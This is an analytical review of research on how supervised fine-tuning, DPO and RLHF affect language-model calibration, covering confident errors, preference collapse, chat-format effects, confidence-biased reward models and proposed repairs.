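The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper's tables contradict each other. In the main table, post-training lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points. In a breakdown by benchmark that covers most of the same models, it raises accuracy by 9 to 15 points. The post-trained Qwen3 8B makes 1,768 confident errors in the main table and 924 in the breakdown. Confident errors multiply in every version of the results, so the direction of the effect is much more reliable than any particular ratio.

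### Which stage does the damage

The theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues covers SFT but not DPO or reinforcement learning, so SFT should largely preserve calibration, while the other two may break it. They tested this on the base model Mistral 7B, a version with SFT only, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. When they measured sampled confidence on open questions, the base and SFT models were fairly well calibrated, and the DPO model was significantly worse.

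In an earlier study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) had attributed miscalibration to SFT. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model and measured its ECE after each pass through the data on three tests: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. SFT generally made calibration worse on all three, and more passes made it worse still. They then applied RLHF for three passes and found no significant further harm.

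The theory can accommodate this result, because a model that sees a small, repetitive set of examples several times can fit them too closely. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of two datasets is consistent with this explanation. Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers that a GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks, harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote, even though the team cut both sets to the same size. After one pass through OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, and its calibration worsened only in later passes. Training only a LoRA adapter also limited the harm.

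The team suspects that the diversity of the answers explains the difference, since Alpaca's form tight clusters of similar text and OpenAssistant's are more evenly spread. Comparing two datasets can't confirm this, because they differ in many other ways. The model's prior knowledge may also matter, which is the subject of *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025).

The experiment shows that light RLHF need not worsen calibration that is already damaged, but it gives little evidence about full-strength RLHF on a well-calibrated model. The model tested had already been through the Alpaca training, so it had less calibration left to lose. The team also ran RLHF with LoRA, which it had just found to be gentle on calibration, and took its preference rankings from GPT-4 instead of people.

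Huang and colleagues followed a longer sequence of stages in Tülu 3, an open project of the Allen Institute for AI that took Llama 3.1 8B through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and published the weights at each step. The answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so differences in length do not distort the comparison. The table shows the share of the 22,267 questions that each version answered with a confidence of at least 0.95. The fourth column shows the share of these confident answers that were wrong.

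| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Errors among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that confident errors grew 13.7-fold. But confident correct answers nearly quadrupled, so the error rate among confident answers only roughly tripled. A calibrated model may get up to 5% of its confident answers wrong. The base model was within that limit, but every later version exceeded it. SFT and DPO each added about four percentage points to the error rate and RLVR added two, so no single stage in this sequence accounts for the whole increase.

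The same team's results for the Mistral family depend heavily on how confidence is measured. Confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The drop is weak evidence that SFT is harmless or helpful, because the SFT model had started to answer in full sentences of about ten tokens. Words such as "the" and "official" have many reasonable alternatives, so their moderate probabilities lower the sentence's average even when the model is sure of the name that matters. The spread of probability over the first token, which does not depend on length, narrowed after SFT and again after DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid the length problem by grouping replies by meaning, so their result for SFT is more reliable.

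### Supervised fine-tuning as a repair

If SFT's effect on calibration depends on the training data, the right data should be able to restore calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested this at Amazon on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. They trained three copies on the same seven tasks, one with SFT, one with reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards, and one with DPO. On tasks with fixed options, they used the probability of the chosen label as the model's confidence. On open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

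| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After further SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After further reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Reinforcement learning and DPO both lowered the ECE, although Xie and colleagues conclude that they degraded reliability. The team attributes the drop to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence doesn't change. That explains most of the drop for reinforcement learning (accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points and ECE fell by 2.8) and about two thirds of it for DPO (3.1 and 4.6). A fairer summary is that neither method fixed the overconfidence and that DPO made confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The experiment does not include the base model, so it cannot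 show how much harm the original reinforcement learning did.

On TriviaQA, the released model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. Its answers were sorted by confidence into ten equal groups, and the fifth group had an average confidence of 1.000 but an accuracy of 45%. After SFT, the fifth group had an average confidence of 0.457 and an accuracy of 44%.

The team calls its repair post-RL SFT with self-distillation, meaning that the training answers come from the model itself. For each mathematics or trivia question, the team sampled the model's answers until one was right, then trained the model on that answer. This preserves the model's own way of reasoning. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when the team trained on the worked solutions that came with them, but rose to 94.6% when it used the model's own solutions. The team also trained the model to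 label a mix of its own answers as right or wrong.

This last step probably explains much of the gain on open questions. It applies the logarithmic loss to predictions of whether an answer is correct, which rewards the model for giving the true probability. Ordinary instruction tuning uses the same loss but has no examples of this kind of prediction, so it can leave a model overconfident. The team tested the repaired model on the same seven tasks that supplied its training data, so the result does not show that the improvement carries over to new kinds of question.

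The repair made the model's confidence more useful. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents for a trivia question only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the released model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because few confidence values fell between those thresholds. With the repaired model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the system searched for 58% of the questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from searching every time.

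Huang and colleagues try to prevent the damage instead, by changing DPO. Let $m$ measure how much more the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than it did before DPO. The DPO loss is $-\ln \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and its slope is $-\sigma(-m)$. The slope gets smaller as $m$ grows but never reaches zero, so training always pushes for a wider margin. The team replaces $m$ in the loss with

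$$\min(m, M),$$

where the cap $M$ is at most 3.8 and is lower when the starting model's probabilities are more spread out. Once $m$ passes $M$, the pair no longer affects training.

A post-trained Mistral 7B began with 1,615 confident errors. After eight passes through the data, standard DPO had raised the number to 2,409, while a capped version of DPO had lowered it to 1,559. After a single pass the two were almost the same, at 1,630 and 1,591, so the cap matters mainly in long training runs. The cap limits the damage but doesn't reverse it, since the capped model's ECE still rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten.

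### What the chat format adds

Post-trained models normally receive their input in a chat template, which marks text as the user's or the assistant's. Base models do not use one, so comparing the two can confuse the effect of the training with the effect of the format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore also ran the post-trained models on MMLU without the template, using the same prompt as for the base models. The average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the post-trained models without the template and 0.220 with it, so training accounts for about five sixths of the increase and the template for the rest.

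The format has a much larger effect in *The Alignment Paradox*. The post-trained Llama 3 8B made 637 confident errors with the template and 108 without it, while the base model made 18, so the template accounts for 85% of the increase. It accounts for about two thirds of the increase for Qwen3 8B and about half for Mistral 7B. For Llama and Qwen, these counts do not support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes in the weights are the dominant cause.

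The two studies measure different things. If the template raises the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.94 to 0.96, the ECE barely changes, but the answer now counts as a confident error. The prompts also differ. Huang and colleagues gave the base models two solved examples but gave none to the post-trained models tested without the template. Both studies find that some of the harm remains without the template, so the format cannot fully explain it.

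Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then used the template to test whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed the model a question with one of its four options as the answer, either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On average, the models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. The difference was 16 percentage points when the team read the probability of "True", 18 when the models stated a percentage, and 27 when they chose from a scale of words. For GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

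This is the reverse of sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, which would have favoured the user's answers. The team suggests that the models treat an answer in their own turn as one they must have had reason to choose. The models had not really chosen most of these answers, though, since the team placed all four options there one after another. Part of the effect may simply come from the wording, because the team asked about "your answer" when it was in the assistant's turn and "the answer" when it was in the user's.

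The result suggests a simple correction: copy the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This lowered the ECE on MMLU by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how the team measured confidence, and also helped on mathematics and open-ended questions. The confidences were still incoherent, because the total for a question's four options should be 100% but averaged between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

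### When calibration error and ranking disagree

Calibration error can also fall while confidence gets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 70B with a version that Nvidia trained with RLHF, measuring confidence by sampling 16 answers to each SimpleQA question. After RLHF, calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.591 to 0.498, or about chance. Temperature scaling would then have no useful signal to rescale.

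This evidence is thin, however, because the comparison used only 200 questions. At that sample size, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.04 or more, so much of the 0.09 drop could be random variation. The starting value was already close to chance. Matta and colleagues also calculate calibration error as the root mean square of the gaps in 20 bins, rather than as ECE. This gives large gaps more weight and can never produce a lower figure than ECE on the same bins.

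Matta and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely answers even more likely. If a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, sampling at this temperature produces the first about 84% of the time. Part of the overconfidence they measured may therefore come from the sampling and not from the model. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this effect by sampling directly from the model's probabilities.

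Huang and colleagues report a similar collapse on more questions. They scored how much repeated answers varied in meaning, and this score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones. One reason is that post-trained models often repeat their mistakes. When the team resampled each confident error ten times, 68% of the errors came back as the same false answer.

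Other ways of reading confidence can still work on post-trained models. Xie and colleagues measured five released models, mostly with label probabilities and the "Yes" or "No" question, and found average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81. One of them, the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4, was well calibrated on three of the four tasks with fixed options, with ECEs of 0.037 or less, but had an ECE of 0.315 when it judged its own trivia answers. No method is always the best. On SimpleQA, Matta and colleagues found that a reasoning version of Qwen had an AUROC of 0.825 with sampled confidence, but 0.596 when asked to check its answer.

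The choice of method also changes the size of the calibration error, but not whether post-training raises or lowers it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their six models about each MMLU option separately. With post-training, the average ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.29 when they used the probability of "True", from 0.39 to 0.61 when the models stated their confidence as a percentage, and from 0.34 to 0.50 when the models stated it in words. The base models' stated percentages were worse calibrated than the post-trained models' probabilities of "True", so changing the method along with the model can make post-training appear to improve calibration.

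| Study | Models | Stages compared | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Base to post-trained | ECE over all options, MMLU | 0.007 to 0.074 |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Six open pairs, 4–70 billion parameters | Base to post-trained, in chat format | ECE of token probability, MMLU | 0.062 to 0.220 |
| Huang and colleagues | Five open pairs, 7–14 billion parameters | Base to post-trained | ECE of token probability, open questions | 0.017–0.097 to 0.262–0.400 |
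| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | Base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | Errors among answers with confidence of at least 0.95 | 4%, 8%, 12%, 13% |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | Base, SFT, RLHF | ECE of token probability | Generally worse after SFT, no significant change after RLHF |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Base, SFT, DPO | Calibration error of sampled confidence | Fairly low until DPO, then clearly higher |
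| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Released model to further SFT | ECE and AUROC | 0.163 to 0.034; 0.806 to 0.879 |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Released model to DPO | ECE and AUROC | 0.163 to 0.117; 0.806 to 0.785 |
| Matta and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Before and after RLHF | Root-mean-square calibration error and AUROC of sampled confidence | 0.365 to 0.325; 0.591 to 0.498 |

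## A Llama model tuned with DPO: how preference training concentrates probability

In the Mistral 7B comparison, sampled confidence stayed fairly close to accuracy until the DPO stage. One likely reason is that DPO's objective, which it shares with RLHF, trains the model to give the answer most raters prefer much more often than raters choose it.

### The probabilities that RLHF aims for

For a single prompt, RLHF looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximize

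$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for reply $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, solve this problem exactly. The solution starts from a candidate:

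$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. When this replaces $r(y)$ in the objective, the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel, leaving

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

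The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best choice. The ideal RLHF model multiplies the old probability of every reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If one reply has a reward one point higher than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

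### One pair of answers

Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. A reward model that fits these raters has $e^{r(y_1)-r(y_2)} = p/(1-p)$, so the odds between the two answers after training are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

DPO reaches the same odds without a reward model. Its margin $m$ is $\beta$ times the change in the log odds between the two answers, and $\sigma(m)$ acts as a forecast that a rater will prefer $y_1$. Averaged over raters, the loss is

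$$-\,p\ln\sigma(m) - (1-p)\ln\sigma(-m).$$

This is the logarithmic score, so it is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$. Solving for the odds gives the equation above. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) proves the same result. DPO thus uses a proper scoring rule, but the rule calibrates the forecast $\sigma(m)$, not the probability that the model will write the answer.

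If 70% of raters prefer one answer to another, the model was equally likely to write either before tuning, and $\beta = 0.1$, the forecast preference rate after tuning is correct, at 0.70. But the odds of writing the preferred answer are $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1, so the model picks it about 99.98% of the time. At $\beta = 1$ it would pick it 70% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

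| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Developers usually use values towards the right of this table. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1.

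These figures describe the end point that training moves toward, and a real run may stop well short of it. They also cover only the odds between two answers. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that both answers can lose probability to other replies even while their ratio moves in the preferred direction. The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving $\beta$. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that the DPO loss can identify only the ratio of reward scale to $\beta$.

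If the data always favour the same answer, $p$ is 1 and the best odds are infinite. This was true of Xie and colleagues' DPO run, where the preferred answer was always the training label and the rejected one was a wrong label or, on open questions, an empty reply.

### Preference collapse

Preference collapse is the gap between the raters' 70% and the model's 99.98%, where the model favours the majority's answer more strongly than the raters do. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* for the extreme case, in which the minority's preference almost disappears. They attribute the gap more to the starting model than to a small $\beta$, because it can appear even at $\beta = 1$ with a perfect reward model.

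If the starting model already matches the raters and gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, RLHF at $\beta = 1$ counts the same preference twice. It multiplies odds of 7 to 3 by another 7 to 3, which raises the preferred answer to 84%. If the starting model instead puts 99% on the answer most raters reject, training at $\beta = 1$ raises the majority's answer only from 1% to 2.3%, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it would rise to 98%. A strong penalty (high $\beta$) therefore preserves the starting model's bias, while a weak one exaggerates the majority's view.

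Xiao, Li and colleagues sampled two replies to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and compared their probabilities. One reply usually had nearly all of the pair's probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because a reply's probability is a product over its tokens and shrinks as the reply gets longer. One long reply can therefore be much more probable than another without the model being confident in a fact.

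The proposed remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability, $-\ln\pi(y)$. The optimal probabilities are then proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which matches the raters' preferences. Applying the bonus to every possible reply made the small model OPT-1.3B produce near-gibberish, probably because the reward model is unreliable on meaningless text. Restricting the bonus to replies that the starting model finds plausible reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% on Llama 2 7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. The researchers did not test whether either model's confidence matched its accuracy.

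Some sharpening is desirable. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of people believe a misconception, a model should know about it but should not repeat it in half of its answers. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the preference data they use, much of it probably through random error, and that raising the majority's share to a high power filters out this noise much as a majority vote would. But sharpening also makes the model's probabilities poorly calibrated. If the answers that 70% of raters prefer are right 70% of the time, a model that gives them 99.98% of the time has the best available answers but is overconfident by 30 points.

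### From preferred replies to the letters A to D

Xiao and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that this collapse explains overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. In their account, a model learns to favour the preferred reply in each training pair too strongly. This bias carries over to pairs it has not seen, and then to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct.

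Their main example is the Tülu version of Llama 3.1 8B. They plot its calibration error after pretraining, SFT, DPO and their own repair, but give numbers only for the last two stages. On 2,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA (elementary science questions), the DPO model was right 62% of the time and had an ECE of 0.195. Three 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna, OLMo 2 and Mistral, had ECEs between 0.142 and 0.201.

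Xiao and colleagues chose these models because they were badly calibrated, and left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests. However, Huang and colleagues found that the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on open questions rose from 0.018 to 0.262 after Meta's post-training. It is also unclear which Tülu model Xiao and colleagues tested, because they link to a version without a DPO label, which may have been through the project's final RLVR stage as well.

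Their experiments show that the models are overconfident but do not test the explanation. The team did not measure how strongly the four models favour one reply over another, and did not retrain a model with a different $\beta$ to see whether its confidence on exam questions changed. The chat format or too much SFT could produce the same reliability diagrams.

Vicuna is another problem for the argument. Xiao and colleagues list it as an RLHF model, but they describe only fine-tuning on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared. On a set of preference pairs, it gave the preferred reply the higher probability only 23% of the time, compared with 71% to 75% for the other three models. One might expect this of a model that never had preference training, yet its ECE on the exam questions was 0.142.

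The experiment by Slocum and colleagues comes closer to a test. The usual penalty does two jobs with a single weight: it keeps the model near its starting point and keeps its probabilities spread out. The team gave the second job its own weight, $\alpha$, so that the best odds for a pair become

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

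Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives ordinary DPO. With $\beta = 0.1$ and even starting odds, the model's share for an answer preferred 70% of the time is 99.98% at $\alpha = 0.1$, 98.6% at $\alpha = 0.2$, and 70% at $\alpha = 1$.

The team started from an SFT version of Mistral 7B and trained several versions of it on the same preference data, which covered chat and reasoning. They measured the probabilities these models assigned to answer letters on MMLU and TruthfulQA. Ordinary DPO made calibration clearly worse than the starting model's. Calibration improved with larger $\alpha$ and eventually surpassed the starting model's, while accuracy stayed similar.

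Only the weight changed, so this is good evidence that the sharpening pressure in preference training also affects multiple-choice answers. In theory, a larger $\alpha$ has the same effect as flattening the probabilities of whole replies, which for a one-letter reply is ordinary temperature scaling. The result is weaker evidence that the letters inherit the raters' exaggerated preferences, because flattening would help an overconfident model whatever the cause of its overconfidence.

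### When calibration costs accuracy

Xiao and colleagues also ask whether a model can regain calibration without losing accuracy. They imagine the most accurate model with an ECE of zero and use its accuracy, $a^*$, as a threshold. A model with accuracy $a$ below $a^*$ is in the "calibratable" regime, and one above it is in the "non-calibratable" regime.

They measure the distance between a model's option probabilities and the ideal model's, and prove that this distance is at least as large as the classwise ECE. They also prove that for any accuracy $a$, some model has a distance of at most $2\,|a^* - a|$. If the threshold $a^*$ is 60%, some model with 50% accuracy has an ECE of at most 0.20, and they argue that models below the threshold can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. A model with 70% accuracy cannot reach zero ECE, because the ideal model is by definition the most accurate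 model with zero ECE.

The second regime is hard to defend as a law about accuracy, because a model of any accuracy above chance can be calibrated without changing its answers. It only has to give each answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, as the constant forecaster did. The regimes make more sense as a description of what fine-tuning tends to produce in a given kind of network. Xiao and colleagues accept that the threshold depends on the architecture and that nobody knows how to calculate it for today's models.

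### Fine-tuning on exam questions

Their method for restoring calibration, calibration-aware fine-tuning, has two versions. The first trains the preference-tuned model on 3,000 questions with the loss $-\ln \pi(\text{correct letter})$, for five passes through the data. The team also tried adding a term that penalizes calibration error, but it made little difference in this version, so they reported results without it. The fall in ECE from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51% therefore comes from supervised fine-tuning alone. This fits the earlier theory, because the loss is a proper scoring rule applied directly to the probabilities being tested.

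The table shows each model before and after this version of the repair. The in-domain test uses new questions from the three training data sources, and the out-of-domain test uses ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Model | ECE, in-domain | ECE, ARC | Accuracy, in-domain | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 0.195 to 0.024 | 0.121 to 0.069 | 62.3% to 64.1% | 78.1% to 80.0% |
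| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 to 0.038 | 0.085 to 0.033 | 43.4% to 44.8% | 52.3% to 61.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 to 0.054 | 0.133 to 0.023 | 62.1% to 66.1% | 66.4% to 70.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 to 0.065 | 0.132 to 0.042 | 63.3% to 65.1% | 75.7% to 78.6% |

The repair improved calibration without reducing accuracy, which rose in every case. The in-domain accuracy gains are too small to explain much of the fall in ECE. On ARC, however, Vicuna's accuracy rose by 9 points and its ECE fell by only 5, so higher accuracy alone could account for the better calibration.

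ARC is a mild test of generalization because it uses the same lettered format as the training questions, which already included elementary science from OpenBookQA. Even so, the Llama model kept more than half of its original error on ARC. Temperature scaling, the team's baseline, did slightly better than the repair on ARC for Llama (0.068 against 0.069) and clearly better for Vicuna (0.022 against 0.033), but much worse for the other two models.

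Some of these comparisons depend on the number of bins used to calculate ECE. When the team repeated the analysis with 14 bins instead of ten, the repaired Llama's in-domain ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.044, and temperature scaling beat the repair for OLMo on both tests. The unrepaired OLMo's ECE on ARC fell from 0.133 to 0.091. The repair still cut the in-domain ECE of all four models by more than half.

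The second version includes the calibration term and also trains the model to predict the text of each question, so that it learns more about the subject. Before each pass, the method sorts the training questions into bins by the model's highest option probability and finds the accuracy in each bin. If the model is 90% confident in one bin but right on 70% of its questions, the target for its top option becomes 0.70. The other options share the remaining probability and keep their ranking. The method then adds the squared gap between the model's probabilities and these targets to the loss.

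There is little evidence that the added term helps. At the strength the team chose, adding it barely changed Llama's ECE (from 0.088 to 0.090) but lowered its accuracy from 90% to 83%. The ECEs of OLMo and Mistral also barely changed. Vicuna's fell from 0.122 to 0.047, but its accuracy dropped from 83% to 60%. A weaker term made the ECE of all four models worse than no term, and a stronger one cut their accuracy to between 39% and 49%.

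Training on question text raised Llama's accuracy on new in-domain questions by 21 points even with the calibration term, but its accuracy on ARC was no higher than with the first version. A general gain in knowledge should have raised both. Overlap between the training and test questions is one possible cause, though the team does not examine it. Xiao and colleagues use these models as their examples of the non-calibratable regime, so the same doubt applies to that evidence.

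Neither version much reduced the quality of the models' ordinary replies. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, GPT-4 preferred the first version's replies to the original model's 52% of the time for Llama, 46% for Vicuna, 62% for OLMo and 47% for Mistral. Scores against stronger reference models moved by no more than 1.3 points. The repaired models also ranked preferred replies above rejected ones at least as often as before. This ranking shows which reply is more probable but not by how much, so the models may still concentrate probability too heavily in free text. The repair trains only the choice of a letter, and Xiao and colleagues leave calibration on open questions to future work.

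## Reward models that score confident answers higher

Sharpening makes a model give the favoured answer too often, whichever answer that is. Overconfidence can also come from what raters favour. If a reward model scores confident-sounding answers higher, a language model trained on those scores will learn to sound sure, whether or not it is right. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found such a bias in reward models and proposed three ways to correct it. Its evidence is about verbalized confidence, not the probabilities that models assign to their answers.

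### Stated confidence before and after preference training

Leng and colleagues compared two pairs of public models. One pair was Llama 3 8B after SFT and after proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, and the other was the Allen Institute's Tülu 2 7B before and after DPO. Each model answered the multiple-choice questions in CommonsenseQA and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The models without preference training used a wide range of ratings, while the PPO and DPO models rated most answers near the top of the scale. They found a similar shift on five other question sets.

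Preference training can also raise accuracy, so higher ratings do not by themselves mean worse calibration. The team ran its own PPO training on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and concluded that it had harmed calibration, but the Llama results do not support this. Across six question sets, each tested with and without written reasoning, Llama's ECE was lower after PPO in nine of the 12 comparisons, mostly because the model got more answers right. For Mistral, ECE changed by less than 0.02 in most comparisons.

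This may be because the model was never asked for its confidence in these PPO runs, so the reward model had no confidence ratings to score. To see what happens when there are ratings to score, the team first tested the reward models alone.

### The same answer with a high or low rating

RewardBench is a public test for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better reply and a worse one. Leng and colleagues added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, and ended each reply with a random whole number, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low confidence. They compared four conditions.

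| Condition | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Better reply, no rating | Worse reply, no rating |
| Reversed | Better reply, low rating | Worse reply, high rating |
| Better reply only | Better reply, high rating | The same reply, low rating |
| Worse reply only | Worse reply, high rating | The same reply, low rating |

The team ran the test on ArmoRM, a reward model built for PPO, and on the DPO version of Tülu 2. A DPO model can act as a reward model because the change in a reply's probability during training implies a score for it.

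Without confidence ratings, both models usually scored the better reply higher. In the reversed condition, they scored the worse reply higher far more often. In the last two conditions, the replies were identical except for the confidence rating, and both models consistently gave the higher score to the reply with the high rating. That is reasonable for the better reply but wrong for the worse one. Other reward models had the same bias to varying degrees. The bias was weaker when the team left out the instruction to state confidence, so the instruction probably makes the models attend more to the rating.

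The team then ran PPO with one of these uncorrected reward models and asked for a confidence rating in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The resulting Llama model rated nearly every answer 10. When it answered GSM8K word problems without any working, it was right 10.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.895, equal to its error rate. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its ratings carried no information about which answers were right. This is the team's best evidence that the bias passes from the reward model to the language model, since the only change from the ordinary run was the request for confidence. The effect on Mistral was weaker, perhaps because the team trained it with a lower learning rate and a stronger penalty for drifting from its starting point.

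### Raters who mark down hedging

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched human ratings for the source of the bias. They studied models from 2023 and sorted replies into three kinds: plain ("It's Nouakchott"), emphatic ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") and hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott").

They first examined how models use such phrases by testing nine models from the GPT, LLaMA 2 and Claude families on 284 MMLU questions with 49 prompts. Only about 5% of answers expressed certainty or doubt unless the prompt encouraged it. Averaged over the prompts that did, 20% of answers were emphatic and 14% hedged. Just 53% of the emphatic answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones, so the phrases carried some information but greatly overstated how often the models were right. Base models in the GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 families hedged more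 often than they emphasized, while the versions trained with RLHF did the reverse.

Zhou and colleagues then scored the three kinds of reply with an open reward model from OpenAssistant. The questions were about capital cities, and each reply was an opening phrase such as "I think it's". Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the usual formula for reward models, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged replies means that a rater would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time.

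Human raters had much weaker preferences than the reward model. In the four preference datasets that OpenAssistant used to train this model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones, so they were biased against hedging but not towards emphasis.

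A 9% difference corresponds to a reward gap of at most about 0.2 points, so the reward model seems to have greatly exaggerated the difference in its data. Part of the exaggeration may come from the test itself, because a bare opening phrase is an unusual input for a reward model. The counts also can't show that raters disliked the hedges themselves. Writers may hedge more when they know less, so hedged answers could be worse on average for other reasons.

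Readers take plain statements as confident, so a model can convey too much confidence without claiming to be sure. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people a trivia question about a capital city and the opening words of an AI's answer. The participants chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time, whether the opening was emphatic or plain. When it was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

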